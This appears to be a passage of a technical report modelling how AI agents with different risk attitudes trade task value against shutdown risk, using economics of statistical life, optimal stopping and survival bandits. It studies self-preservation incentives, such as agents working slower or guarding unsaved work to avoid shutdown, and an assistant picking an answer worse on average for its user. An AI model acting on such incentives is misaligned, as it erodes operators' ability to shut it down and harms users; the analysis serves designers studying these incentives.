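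Combining the exponential with discounting breaks stationarity. If U depends on exp(−k(v₁ + βv₂ + β²v₃ + …)), an agent looking ahead from period 2 faces the same kind of problem with kβ in place of k. With β = 0.9, its risk aversion falls by about 65% over ten periods just because time has passed.

The multiplicative form has as many parameters as the standard one, with k replacing the discount rate. A positive k also makes an agent impatient when it may be shut down. In continuous time, with period value arriving at rate v(t), integrating by parts gives

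E[U] = ∫ v(t) · exp(−∫₀ᵗ (μ(s) + kv(s)) ds) dt.

This is the additive formula with kv added to the hazard. Bommier explains that someone who might die early should take good things early, so that even a short life includes some.

*Preferences for Consumption Streams* derives a multiplicative form differently. Its conditions also include utility independence, but it assumes correlation aversion from the start, so it gives no separate reason for that aversion.

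### Objections to the exponential

The multiplicative form makes an agent that is certain to survive perfectly patient, so it is indifferent between a reward today and the same reward in period 1,000. This is an odd way to rank sure rewards when users are waiting for results. Bommier and colleagues acknowledge that no expected-utility agent can combine stationarity, pure time preference and aversion to lifetime risk.

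An agent can have all three if it gives up expected utility. "Risk-sensitive" preferences define the value of a run recursively:

Vₜ = vₜ − (β/k) · ln E[exp(−kVₜ₊₁)].

Setting β = 1 gives the multiplicative agent's ranking, and letting k go to zero gives the discounted sum. In *Risk Aversion and Life-Cycle Savings*, LeGrand compares risk-sensitive preferences with Epstein–Zin preferences, the recursive preferences usually used in finance. Risk-sensitive preferences never favor a dominated lottery, whereas Epstein–Zin preferences sometimes do. However, a risk-sensitive agent's choices change when consumption is scaled up or down.

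With β below 1, the agent also cares about when it learns outcomes, even if it cannot act on the information. Stanca shows that this complicates its attitude to correlation. When outcomes are more strongly correlated over time, an early outcome reveals more about later ones, so an agent that prefers to learn outcomes early has a reason to accept the correlation.

Another problem is that the multiplicative agent becomes more impatient as it earns more. If it earns value at a constant rate v, its discount rate is μ + kv. With μ = 0.1 and k = 0.1, an agent that earns 1 per unit of time discounts at 20%, and one that earns 5 discounts at 60%. It is hard to see why a more productive agent should care so much less about its later output.

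Under aversion, U also can never exceed 1/k. With k = 0.1 and periods worth 1, an agent prefers seven certain periods to a gamble with a 50% chance of any number of periods, however large, and a 50% chance of none. The discounting agent with β = 0.9 made the same choice, so this caution does not distinguish the multiplicative form from the usual one. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* shows that if utility is unbounded both above and below, the agent must either be additive or reverse its preferences over some attributes. In the Keeney–Raiffa form, the reversal happens when a factor 1 + Ku turns negative, because the agent then prefers less value in the other periods.

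The most important objection for a designer arises when there are many agents. Bommier and colleagues describe an ethical dispute over planners who accept lower expected welfare for each individual to reduce the risk to the total. When the risks are independent, making each agent risk-averse does not even achieve that reduction. An agent with k = 0.2 would accept 4.5 certain periods in place of the ten-period run with permanent shutdown. If 1,000 copies did so, the operator would lose about 1,360 of 5,860 expected periods of work to remove a risk that had already largely averaged out. The axioms show which kind of risk aversion is consistent over time, but they don't justify a positive k.

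### How far risk seeking can go

Utility has no ceiling for a risk-seeking agent. Suppose it earns value at a constant rate v and faces a constant hazard μ, with no limit on its run. Long runs become rarer at rate μ, while their utility grows at rate |k|v. Averaging over run lengths gives

E[U] = v/(μ + kv),

provided that μ + kv is positive. For a negative k, expected utility is infinite once |k|v reaches μ. With v = 1 and μ = 0.1, the average run lasts 10 units of time, and the agent's valuation changes as follows.

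| k | Expected utility | Equally good certain length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 6.9 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| −0.05 | 20 | 13.9 |
| −0.09 | 100 | 25.6 |
| −0.1 or below | infinite | none |

*Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) studies the same effect in discrete time, in systems that multiply rewards instead of adding them. In one example, an agent chooses between a guaranteed factor of 4 and a loop that doubles the product at each step and continues with probability 2/5. The loop averages only 5/3 doublings, fewer than the two needed for a factor of 4, but its expected product is 6. If we raise the chance of continuing to 1/2, the loop is still certain to end and lasts only two steps on average, but its expected product is infinite. A sum of rewards cannot diverge in this way, because each state contributes its reward multiplied by the expected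 number of visits.

The agent cannot compare plans that all have infinite expected utility. With k = −0.2 and μ = 0.1, earning 1 per unit of time and earning 0.6 both have infinite expected utility, so the agent has no reason to choose the better one.

Limiting the run to a fixed number of periods makes the expectation finite, but it still depends on very unlikely events. An agent with k = −0.2, a 10% hazard per period and at most 100 periods worth 1 each has about one chance in 38,000 of completing them all, and that outcome supplies about half of its expected utility. A small error in the estimated hazard, or a change in the limit, could then determine what the agent does.

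If a risk-averse agent's period values are negative, its expected utility instead falls to minus infinity once k|v| reaches μ. Bommier and colleagues avoid divergence by assuming that k is not negative and that consumption is bounded.

### Quality times duration, and tasks that need every step

Health economists score a life by multiplying its quality by its duration, but this score is additive. Ten years at a quality of 0.7 count as seven quality-adjusted life years, the same total as adding 0.7 for each year. The score is therefore neutral to length risk.

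The formula can look risk-seeking if quality and duration are the two attributes in Richard's test. Suppose quality is 1 or 0.5 and duration is 20 or 10 years. An even chance of both high or both low has an expected value of 12.5, while one high and one low always gives 10. The agent prefers the first option because an extra year adds more value when quality is higher. Within a life of fixed length, it is still indifferent to how good and bad years are combined.

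A task that succeeds only if every step does also involves a product, but of probabilities rather than utilities. If ten independent steps each succeed with probability 0.9, the task succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An agent that adds up the value of completed tasks can use this figure without being drawn to risk.

But if we treat the steps as periods, the agent seeks risk in Richard's test, since one success out of two is worth nothing. If we scale the multiplicative form so that complete success always has a utility of 1, the utility of every incomplete run goes to zero as k falls towards minus infinity, which matches the all-or-nothing task. Whether the agent counts as risk-neutral or extremely risk-seeking therefore depends on whether a period is a whole task or a single step.

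## How much task value will each kind of agent give up to avoid shutdown?

An agent can often lower its risk of shutdown by doing less of its task, for example by working more slowly or spending time on backups. The value it places on survival is the most period value it will give up now to remove a small immediate risk of shutdown, divided by the size of that risk. An agent that will give up at most 0.1 to remove a 1% risk values survival at 10.

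If agents know when their runs will end, a temporally risk-averse agent will give up more task value to avoid shutdown than an additive one, and a risk-seeking agent will give up less. This does not hold for agents that earn value steadily under a constant hazard. The calculations below assume that agents keep all the value they have already earned, so they lose only future value if they are shut down. An agent that would also forfeit its past earnings would lose more.

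### The payment that makes the agent indifferent

Suppose an agent has already earned value P and faces an immediate shutdown risk of ε, which it can remove by giving up value x for certain. Let F be the value it will earn from now on if it survives that risk. F is uncertain because the agent may still be shut down later, and V is the average of F.

The additive agent expects P − x + V if it gives up x in task value to avoid shutdown, and P + (1 − ε)V if it does not. The two are equal when x = εV, so it will give up at most V, the expected future value, per unit of shutdown probability removed.

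For the exponential form, U = (1 − exp(−kS))/k, let m be the expectation of exp(−kF). If the agent pays, the expectation of exp(−kS) is exp(−kP) · exp(kx) · m. If it does not pay, a shutdown leaves it with no future value, and exp(0) = 1, so the expectation is exp(−kP) · (ε + (1 − ε)m). Setting the two equal and dividing by exp(−kP) · m gives

exp(kx) = 1 + ε(1/m − 1).

For a small risk, exp(kx) is approximately 1 + kx, and the willingness to pay is

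x/ε = (1/m − 1)/k.

The formula works for positive and negative k as long as m is finite. As k approaches zero, m is approximately 1 − kV and the formula gives V again.

Reinforcement learning uses the same exponential utility. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives its certainty equivalent, which in this report's notation is C = −ln(m)/k. Substituting C into the formula for how much task value the agent will give up gives (exp(kC) − 1)/k, which separates two effects of risk aversion. Risk aversion lowers C when the future is uncertain, because the agent values that future at less than its average. But it also makes the agent give up more to protect a future of any given C, because the agent is accepting a small certain loss to avoid a small chance of a large one.

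### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is a close counterpart to this quantity in economics. If 10,000 people would each pay $500 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $5 million, the total they would pay to prevent one death on average. Bommier and Villeneuve define it as the rate at which a person will trade consumption for a lower death rate.

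Their model has a function u for the utility of current consumption and a function g for the rate at which current consumption reduces the weight on later utility. If EU is the expected utility of the remaining life, the value of a statistical life is

EU/(u′ − g′ · EU).

In the additive model, g is constant, so g′ is zero and the value is EU/u′. In the multiplicative model, g = ku and k · EU = 1 − m, so the expression becomes (1/m − 1)/(ku′). This is the agent's willingness to pay divided by u′. Dividing by u′ converts utility into consumption, so the division is unnecessary for an agent that gives up period value.

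### Why the shape of the remaining run matters

Suppose an agent earns value at a rate of 1 and faces a constant hazard μ of 0.1, with no limit on its run. Its expected utility is 1/(μ + k), as in the previous section, so m = μ/(μ + k). The willingness to pay is then

((μ + k)/μ − 1)/k = 1/μ = 10.

Every exponential agent with finite expected utility gives up 10, the same as the additive agent, whatever the value of k. With k = 0.1, for instance, the agent values its uncertain future at only 6.9 certain units, but its extra caution about losing those units raises the amount it gives up to exactly 10.

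Now suppose the run will certainly end after ten periods and nothing else threatens it. The average future value is still 10, but no uncertainty lowers C, so only the extra caution remains. An agent with k = 0.1 will give up 17.2 in task value, the additive agent 10, and an agent with k = −0.1 only 6.3.

The table adds two other futures with the same average.

| Future value | Standard deviation | k = 0.1 | k = 0 | k = −0.05 |
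|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain | 0 | 17.2 | 10 | 7.9 |
| Even chance of 5 or 15 | 5 | 14.1 | 10 | 8.2 |
| Constant hazard of 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One-in-four chance of 40, otherwise nothing | 17.3 | 3.3 | 10 | 12.3 |

For small k, expanding m gives a simple rule. If σ is the standard deviation of future value, the willingness to pay is approximately

V + (k/2)(V² − σ²).

Slight risk aversion therefore increases the task value an agent will give up to avoid shutdown when the standard deviation of its future value is below the average, and decreases it when the standard deviation is above the average. The two are equal when the agent earns value at a steady rate under a constant hazard. If the agent is unsure which of several constant hazards it faces, the standard deviation is larger than the average, so slight risk aversion makes it give up less than its expected future value.

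Temporal risk aversion alone does not make an agent give up more task value to avoid shutdown. Lowering k to make an agent less inclined to avoid shutdown may have no effect, or the opposite effect, unless most of the agent's runs end at about the same time.

A strongly risk-seeking agent won't give up unlimited task value either, because for negative k the formula never exceeds 1/|k| per unit of risk. An agent with k = −0.2, a hazard of 0.1 and a limit of 100 units of time has an expected utility of about 220,000, but it gives up only 5.0 units of value per unit of risk. This is because giving up value now also reduces its utility in the long, successful runs that contribute most to its expected utility.

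### How the payment changes as a run gets shorter

When the end date is certain, each agent will give up less task value to avoid shutdown as the end approaches, and the amount falls fastest for the risk-averse agent. As the time left drops from ten periods to five, it falls by 62% for the risk-averse agent (k = 0.1), 50% for the additive agent and 38% for the risk-seeking agent (k = −0.1). Under a constant hazard, the amount does not fall, because an agent that has survived for a long time has the same prospects as a new one.

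Human lives are closer to the case with an end date, because death rates are low for decades and then climb. Bommier and Villeneuve show that when consumption is constant, the value of a statistical life is a discounted sum of the person's expected future years. The discount rate is the rate for consumption, after allowing for the chance of death, minus the person's mortality risk aversion. In the multiplicative model with a period value of 1, mortality risk aversion is k.

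If the end date is certain, the rate for consumption is zero, so the agent discounts future years at −k and gives distant years more weight. If the hazard is constant, the rate for consumption is also k, and the two cancel. The paper rules out a constant hazard by assuming that death rates eventually rise without limit, but the cancellation follows from its definitions.

When Bommier and Villeneuve fitted this model to the wage data described earlier, they found mortality risk aversion of roughly 9–11% a year. People who discount consumption at 3%, 5% or 7% would discount years of life at −5.9%, −4.6% or −3.7%, respectively. The additive model fits the data well only with a discount rate of −8.1% for both consumption and years of life, which is implausible.

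The difference between the models can change which public policy is worth more. Bommier and Villeneuve compared two imaginary programmes, a proportional one that cuts every death rate by the same percentage and a uniform one that cuts every death rate by the same amount. The proportional programme saves twice as many lives, but mostly those of old people. Measured by the total people would pay, the uniform programme is worth 75–94% as much as the proportional one under the additive model, and 172–195% as much under the model with mortality risk aversion.

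These figures depend on one set of wage estimates, and other studies find a smaller decline in the value of life at older ages. They also concern the relative value of survival at different ages more than its overall level. Bommier separates the two by setting the value of life at age 40 to $5 million in both an additive and a risk-averse model. Around age 80, the value in the additive model is 3.4 times that in the risk-averse model.

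### Discounting is not a substitute for shutdown

Programmers often represent a chance of termination by a discount factor, which doesn't change how an additive agent values its options. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2024) shows that it does change a risk-averse agent's values. In the paper's simplest example, an agent receives −0.2 at every step. In one version it continues to the next step with probability 0.9, and in the other it always continues but discounts future rewards by 0.9 per step. A risk-neutral agent values the two identically. As risk aversion increases, the value with real termination falls, while the discounted value stays the same because the discounted total is certain.

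Replacing the later shutdown hazard with a discount factor also distorts estimates of how much task value an agent will give up to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of task value in each period it survives and faces a 10% hazard per period, so its expected future value is 9. With k = 0.1, it will give up 8.6 units of task value per unit of immediate shutdown risk avoided. If the later hazard is replaced with a discount factor of 0.9, the future value becomes a certain 9, and the amount given up rises to 14.6. A designer who used the discounted model would therefore overestimate this agent's resistance to shutdown by about 70%.

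The exact result for a constant hazard also fails if the agent discounts future value for reasons other than the hazard. *A Bird in the Hand is Worth Two in the Grave* (Bommier, Harenberg and Le Grand, 2016) gives a formula for the value of life that covers the risk-sensitive preferences described earlier. With a hazard of 0.1 and a discount rate of 5%, an agent that earns value at a rate of 1 gives up 7.3 to avoid shutdown if k = 0.1, 6.7 if k = 0 and 6.3 if k = −0.05. Discounting reduces the variation in total value more than it reduces the average, so risk aversion now slightly raises the amount the agent gives up.

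That paper also finds that when being alive has a positive value, people who are more averse to risk save less, because they want to enjoy their money before they might die. Some earlier models had found the opposite. The paper traces this to utility functions that implicitly made life worse than death, so that a long life was the bad outcome to prepare for.

An agent that loses 1 in each of ten certain periods will give up task value to be shut down, rather than to avoid shutdown. Per unit of shutdown probability, it will give up 6.3 if k = 0.1, 10 if k = 0, and 17.2 if k = −0.1. In this case, the risk-averse agent (k = 0.1) gives up the least.

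### Larger risks

A willingness to pay per unit of risk strictly applies only to small risks. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019) makes this point about human choices and calls the figure the "small-risk value of life". An expert asked about chances of death between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20 gave answers that implied a median value of $20 million, or $20 for each one-in-a-million chance. The answers stayed within a factor of two of a straight line, which suggests that the small-risk approximation can be useful even at a 5% risk.

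For the exponential agent, the exact payment is x = ln(1 + ε(1/m − 1))/k. The payments below assume that the future value is certain to be 10.

| Immediate risk removed | k = 0.1 | k = 0 | k = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 1.59 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 6.20 | 5.00 | 3.80 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The amounts the three agents will give up differ most, in proportion, when the risk of shutdown is small. When shutdown is certain unless they pay to avoid it, their attitudes to risk make no difference because there is no gamble, and all three will give up everything they expect to earn.

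How much an agent will give up also depends on when it has to do so. Suppose an additive agent with an expected future value of 10 can cut an immediate shutdown risk from 50% to 40%. It will give up to 1 unit now, or promise up to 1.67 units of its future value, because it has to keep that promise only if it survives. Economists call the human version the "dead-anyway" effect. People facing a high risk of death will spend more to reduce it, since the money would be of little use to them if they died.

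*Risk Aversion and the Value of Mortality Risk* (Eeckhoudt and Hammitt, 2001) discusses this effect while asking whether people who dislike financial risk place a higher value on survival. The paper treats the common belief that they do as puzzling, because a risk of death is a gamble between two fixed outcomes, and the formula for the value of a statistical life contains the slope of utility but not its curvature.

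Whether a more risk-averse person will pay more to reduce the risk of death depends on what stays fixed when risk aversion increases. Suppose two people care nothing about wealth left after death, and they have the same utility at zero wealth and at current wealth. The risk-averse person's utility is flatter at current wealth, so that person loses less utility from a small payment and has a higher value of statistical life. If instead their utilities have the same level and slope at current wealth, they have the same value of statistical life, and the risk-averse person pays less to eliminate a larger risk. The published version, *Does risk aversion increase the value of mortality risk* (2004), concludes that the relationship is ambiguous under many plausible assumptions.

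The comparisons of exponential agents above vary only k, holding fixed the period values and the odds of each run length. The ambiguity remains because the same change in k has different effects on different futures.

### Fast work or safe work

An agent may also have to choose between speed and safety for the rest of its run. Suppose one plan gains 3 per period with a 20% chance of shutdown each period, and the other gains 1 per period with a 10% chance. The agent gets a period's value only if it survives the whole period.

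An agent completes four periods on average under the fast plan and nine under the safe plan. The additive agent expects a total of 4 × 3 = 12 from the fast plan and 9 × 1 = 9 from the safe plan, so it works fast.

For an exponential agent, m must satisfy

m = h + (1 − h) · exp(−kv) · m,

because it either shuts down with nothing or banks v and faces the same prospect again. Solving for m and substituting gives

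(1/m − 1)/k = ((1 − h)/h) · (1 − exp(−kv))/k.

This figure is the average number of completed periods multiplied by the utility of one period's value. A plan with a higher figure has a higher expected utility, so the agent can use the figure to choose between plans.

| | Fast: 3 per period, 20% hazard | Safe: 1 per period, 10% hazard | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 12 | 9 | fast |
| k = 0.3 | 7.9 | 7.8 | fast |
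| k = 0.5 | 6.2 | 7.1 | safe |

The switch comes at a k of about 0.32. The choice of plan depends on k here because value arrives in lumps, and the fast plan's lumps are larger. The result that k makes no difference under a constant hazard assumed that value arrives continuously. At k = 0.5, a lump of 3 has only about twice the utility of a lump of 1. The fast plan also has a 20% chance of ending with nothing, compared with 10% for the safe plan.

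The choice reverses when value arrives in smaller, more frequent amounts. If both plans deliver value after each third of a period, and the chance of surviving a full period under each plan is unchanged, the figures at k = 0.5 become 10.2 for the fast plan and 8.6 for the safe one. If value arrives continuously, they are 13.4 and 9.5 for every k for which they are finite.

In the continuous case, total value under each plan follows an exponential distribution, and the plan with the higher average has a better chance of exceeding any given amount. Every agent that wants more value therefore chooses that plan, whether φ is an exponential, a logarithm or any other increasing function. The most such an agent will give up to halve its hazard permanently is half of its value rate.

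With a deadline, the amount an agent will give up depends on k again. If the run must stop after ten units of time, an additive agent will give up at most 20% of the value rate to halve a hazard of 0.1. The limit is 24% for an agent with k = 0.1 and 16% for one with k = −0.1. All three limits are below half because the deadline would cut short many of the longer runs that the lower hazard makes possible.

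How a designer credits work can therefore affect how cautious the agent is. A risk-averse agent credited only at distant checkpoints has a reason to slow down, and more frequent credit would remove that reason. But some work has value only when it is finished. If a half-finished repair is useless to the customer, crediting the agent for half a repair would misstate what it has achieved.

### Does it matter how much the agent has already earned?

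Past value P cancels out of both formulas for how much task value an agent will give up to avoid shutdown, for the reason given in the previous section. An additive or exponential agent will therefore give up the same amount to protect the same future, however much value it has already earned.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, show that these two forms also have a computational advantage. An agent can optimise them exactly by working backwards from the final step, choosing the best action in each state without knowing what it earned before reaching that state. Without discounting, the only continuous objectives that allow this are the average total, the exponential form and objectives equivalent to them.

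For other objectives, the state must include the running total. A common example is conditional value at risk, which averages over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Marthe and colleagues note that adding the total requires much more computation, because the agent needs a plan for every amount it might have earned.

For a general φ, the willingness to pay to remove a small risk is

(E[φ(P + F)] − φ(P)) / E[φ′(P + F)].

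The numerator is the utility shutdown would destroy, and the denominator is the utility the agent loses for each unit of task value it gives up. Both can change with P. The next table shows how much task value four agents with a certain future value of 10 will give up to avoid a 10% risk of immediate shutdown.

| φ(S) | Nothing banked | 10 banked | 100 banked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + S) | 2.3 | 1.31 | 1.04 |
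| Exponential, k = 0.1 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| S (additive) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| S² | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

If the logarithmic agent has accumulated nothing, shutdown would cause it to lose its entire lifetime total, and it will give up almost a quarter of its future task value to avoid a 10% risk of shutdown. Once it has accumulated 100, shutdown would reduce its total from 110 to 100, and it gives up almost the same amount as an additive agent. The risk-seeking agent with utility S² gives up more as it accumulates more, since each further unit is worth more to it when its total is already large.

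A logarithmic agent is therefore most reluctant to be shut down at the start of its run. If an operator reset the agent's running total between tasks, the agent would become that reluctant again each time, even if its prospects had not changed.

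## When should an agent stop to protect what it has accumulated?

The previous calculations assumed that the agent banks its value, so it keeps what it has earned if it is shut down. But some value is forfeitable, meaning that the agent loses it at shutdown. For example, if an agent has rewritten half of a large program without saving, shutdown destroys the rewrite as well as the chance to finish it. An agent with forfeitable value has to decide when to stop and secure it.

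### The burglar problem

Mathematicians study this decision as the "burglar problem". Every successful burglary adds to the burglar's loot, but he loses all of it if the police catch him, so he must choose when to retire. According to *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on optimal stopping, he should retire when another burglary would no longer raise his expected loot.

Suppose an agent has s units of unsaved value. It can stop and secure s, or work for one more period and then stop. If it works, it ends with s + v with probability 1 − h and with nothing otherwise. It should work if

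(1 − h) · U(s + v) > U(s).

For the additive agent, this means that the expected gain, (1 − h)v, exceeds the expected loss, hs. It should therefore stop when s reaches (1 − h)v/h. With v = 1 and h = 0.1, the threshold is 9. For the exponential agent, substituting U = (1 − exp(−ks))/k and solving for s gives a threshold of

s* = (1/k) · ln[(1 − (1 − h) · exp(−kv))/h].

| k | Threshold | Periods worked before stopping | Chance of completing them | Average value secured |
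|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 7 | 48% | 3.35 |
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 39% | 3.49 |
| −0.05 | 12.4 | 13 | 25% | 3.30 |
| −0.1 | 29.3 | 30 | 4% | 1.27 |

The risk-averse agent with k = 0.1 secures only 4% less on average than the additive agent, and it is noticeably more likely to finish with something. Forfeiture reduces the average far more than this difference in risk attitude does. If the additive agent kept what it had earned when it was shut down, it could run without limit and expect 9 instead of 3.49.

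Each threshold also equals the certainty equivalent, C, of an unlimited run with banked value. By the same reasoning as for the fast and safe plans, C satisfies U(C) = (1 − h) · U(C + v), which is the equation for the stopping threshold. An agent that would accept 6.2 units in place of the banked run will also stop to protect 6.2 units of unsaved work.

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) shows that, in continuous time, an agent should wait while its reward grows proportionally faster than it discounts the future, and collect when the two rates are equal. A reward that grows steadily from zero has a proportional growth rate of 1/t at time t, so an agent whose discount rate is a hazard of 0.1 should collect at t = 10. The discrete threshold is slightly lower because an agent that fails to complete a period gains nothing from it.

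If the gain from each period is random, the additive agent's threshold depends only on the average gain, but the exponential agent's threshold also depends on the spread. When each successful period brings 0 or 2 with equal probability, the additive threshold stays at 9, while the exponential threshold for k = 0.1 drops from 6.2 to 6.0.

### Why looking one step ahead is enough

An agent that only compares stopping now with stopping after one more period can stop too early. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives an example in which the payoffs are 1, 0, 2 and then 0 forever. The agent stops immediately and gets 1, but it would have got 2 by waiting two periods.

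This mistake cannot happen in the burglar problem, because successful periods never reduce the accumulated value. An agent above the threshold stays above it after another success, so one more period will still be a bad bet. The chapter calls problems with this property monotone.

The proof works backwards from a deadline. With one period left, an agent above the threshold prefers to stop. With two periods left, it knows it would stop after the next one, so it again chooses between stopping now and working for one more period, and it stops. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date.

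Without a deadline, the argument has no last period to start from. *burglar problem* (2016), a note on the same puzzle, points out that a standard theorem then doesn't guarantee that an optimal policy exists. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* adds a condition that does guarantee one, and the problem meets it if the largest loot the burglar could ever hold has a finite expectation. For an exponential agent, the same condition applies to the utility of that loot. It always holds when k is positive, because utility can't exceed 1/k.

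A strongly risk-seeking agent never stops to save what it has accumulated, so shutdown eventually destroys everything. With v = 1 and h = 0.1, this happens when k is about −0.105 or below, because one more period then looks worthwhile however much the agent has accumulated. The expected utility of a banked run becomes infinite at the same threshold.

The one-step argument also fails if the agent can lose value in a period, since an agent above the threshold might fall below it again. Stopping at a fixed threshold is still optimal for the burglar in that case, but proving this requires a different argument. Christensen and Irle (2017), in *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping*, extend the monotone method to multidimensional versions of the burglar problem and to payoffs that are products as well as sums.

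### Saving and then carrying on

Unlike the burglar, a software agent can often save its work and continue. If saving takes no time or other resources, the agent should save after every period, which effectively protects all the value it has accumulated.

Suppose instead that saving takes a whole period, with the usual 10% hazard, and secures everything earned since the last save. An agent that saves after every n working periods survives each cycle with probability p = 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. The additive agent's expected total is V = p(n + V), so V = pn/(1 − p), which is highest at n = 4, where V is 5.8. With exponential utility, the same calculation gives a best n of 3 for k = 0.1 and 5 for k = −0.05.

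These intervals are much closer together than the thresholds of 6.2, 9 and 12.4. Attitude to risk matters less when the agent can save repeatedly, because each gamble risks only a few periods of work. A designer worried about an agent that guards its unsaved work can therefore make saving easier instead of changing the agent's utility function.

### The asset protection principle

Forfeitable value also changes how much an additive agent will give up to avoid shutdown. With banked value and a constant hazard, the agent will give up 9 per unit of risk, however much it has earned. If it must stop work to secure its gains, and can trade value it has secured elsewhere for safety, it will give up 3.5 per unit of risk at the start of the run, 5.9 after five successful periods and 9 after nine. It becomes more protective as it accumulates value, even though its utility function is linear.

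Behavioural ecologists call a similar pattern in animals the asset protection principle, which Clark proposed in 1994. The asset is the animal's reproductive value, meaning the number of offspring it can still expect to have. Death destroys all of it, so an animal with more reproductive value has more to lose. In this literature, "risk" usually means danger to life rather than variation in outcomes, as in the review *Recent models for adaptive personality differences* (Dingemanse and Wolf, 2010).

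*Asset protection in juvenile salmon* (Reinhardt, 2002) tested two predictions of Clark's model in a more realistic setting. The first is that animals should avoid predators more as they accumulate assets. The second is that they should generally accept more danger later in the feeding season, because an animal of a given size then has less growth ahead of it and so loses less by dying.

Reinhardt's simplest salmon model, in which the chance of surviving the winter rises linearly with size, gave the same results as Clark's. Adding field data and a fitness function strengthened the protective effect but changed its timing. The model predicted that salmon facing a midsummer food shortage would feed more in spring to prepare for it. An agent that expects a dangerous or unproductive stretch of work could have the same reason to take risks early.

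Evidence from animals is mixed. In *Life stage shapes condition-dependent foraging under predation risk in an electric fish*, Poon and Crampton (2026) kept 23 adult and 21 juvenile sand knifefish under artificial moonlight. These fish normally hide when the moon is bright, because predators can see them. Adults in above-average condition spent little or no time active at full moon. A model fitted to the adults predicted 57 minutes of activity a night for the thinnest fish, which weighed about a third less than a typical wild fish of the same length.

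Poon and Crampton found no such relationship in juveniles. They had predicted this because adults of the species have one breeding season left and little time to recover, whereas juveniles have another year. But the two groups spent different lengths of time on the controlled diets, which may explain part of the difference. An earlier meta-analysis found that condition usually affects risk-taking more in juveniles than in adults.

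Evidence from mice gives the principle less support. *Body mass and sex, but not breeding condition and season, influence open‐field exploration in the yellow‐necked mouse* reports no effect of breeding condition or season, although the principle would lead us to expect both to matter.

Accumulated assets can also change the hazard an agent faces. Dingemanse and Wolf describe models in which bold animals accumulate assets and then become cautious, so that differences between individuals fade. But if animals in better condition are less likely to be eaten, bold animals feed more, become safer and can stay bold, so the differences persist. Hazard independence fails in this case because the hazard depends on what the animal has accumulated.

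### When past rewards keep the agent running

Jarne Ornia and colleagues analyse an artificial agent in this position. In their "survival bandit" model, the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random rewards, which may be negative. The agent starts with a budget, and each reward is added to it. The run ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the budget reaches zero. The budget might represent a trading firm's capital or a user's patience with an assistant.

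The agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards, but it can't lose more than it has. An outcome of −100 costs an agent with a budget of 10 only 10. If R is the reward from an action and b′ is the budget it leads to, the value of taking that action with a budget of b is

E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) · v(b′), summing over budgets b′ above zero,

where v(b′) is the value of continuing with budget b′.

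The first term reflects limited liability. It favours gambles because the agent does not bear the full loss in the worst outcomes. The second term is the value of surviving to later rounds, and it favours caution.

All rewards are added to the budget, so their sum equals the final budget minus the initial one. Termination reduces the budget to zero, so the agent can lose its past rewards, as the burglar can lose his loot. Unlike the loot, past rewards also protect the agent by absorbing later losses. A larger budget therefore gives the agent more to lose but makes losing it less likely.

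The paper's main example is an AI assistant whose user will end the conversation if accumulated satisfaction runs out. A satisfied user is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one.

| Action | Possible rewards | Average reward | Value with a budget of 10 and one round left |
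|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10, the assistant loses 10 in either bad outcome. The moderate answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and the extreme one 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. The assistant therefore gives the extreme answer, even though that answer is 2.5 points worse on average for a user who bears the whole loss. In the last round, it makes this choice with any budget below 50. At 50 or above, it stands to lose enough that the moderate answer is at least as good.

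When many rounds remain and its budget is low, the assistant asks for detail and builds up the user's satisfaction slowly. In the paper's calculations, it no longer takes the risky action once the horizon passes some length between 100 and 200 rounds.

A rough calculation shows why the horizon must be so long. An assistant with a budget of 10 needs 21 to survive one dissatisfied user. It can get there by asking 11 questions, or by giving one extreme answer and then asking one question. The slower route leaves nine fewer rounds for later, when each could earn about 7, so it loses about 63. The faster route has a 5% chance of ending the run, and the expected loss from that risk reaches 63 only when about 180 rounds remain.

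### What the theorems show

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that for any number of remaining rounds, there is a budget above which the agent always chooses the action with the highest average reward. A budget that covers the worst possible loss in every remaining round is enough, and this amount falls as the end approaches. It can be more than the agent needs. For the assistant's last round it is 100, while the calculation above gives 50.

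Two further theorems cover caution at low budgets. Suppose one action is always the safest, and at low budgets its chance of surviving the next round is higher than any other action's by at least β. The agent chooses it if

β ≥ (ε + v_max − v_min)/v_max,

where ε is the most immediate reward it could give up by doing so, and v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest values of continuing. With a long horizon, v_max is large. If an agent can recover from a low budget in a few rounds, v_min is nearly as large, and even a small gain in safety is enough. The paper offers this as an intuition and does not prove that the right-hand side shrinks in every problem.

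The other theorem concerns survival to the end of the run. If P is the chance of surviving that long, r is the average return in runs that survive, and b is the current budget, an action is worth rP − b(1 − P). The second term is the expected loss of the budget through termination. The agent chooses the safest action if the improvement in P, multiplied by b, is at least as large as the reduction in rP.

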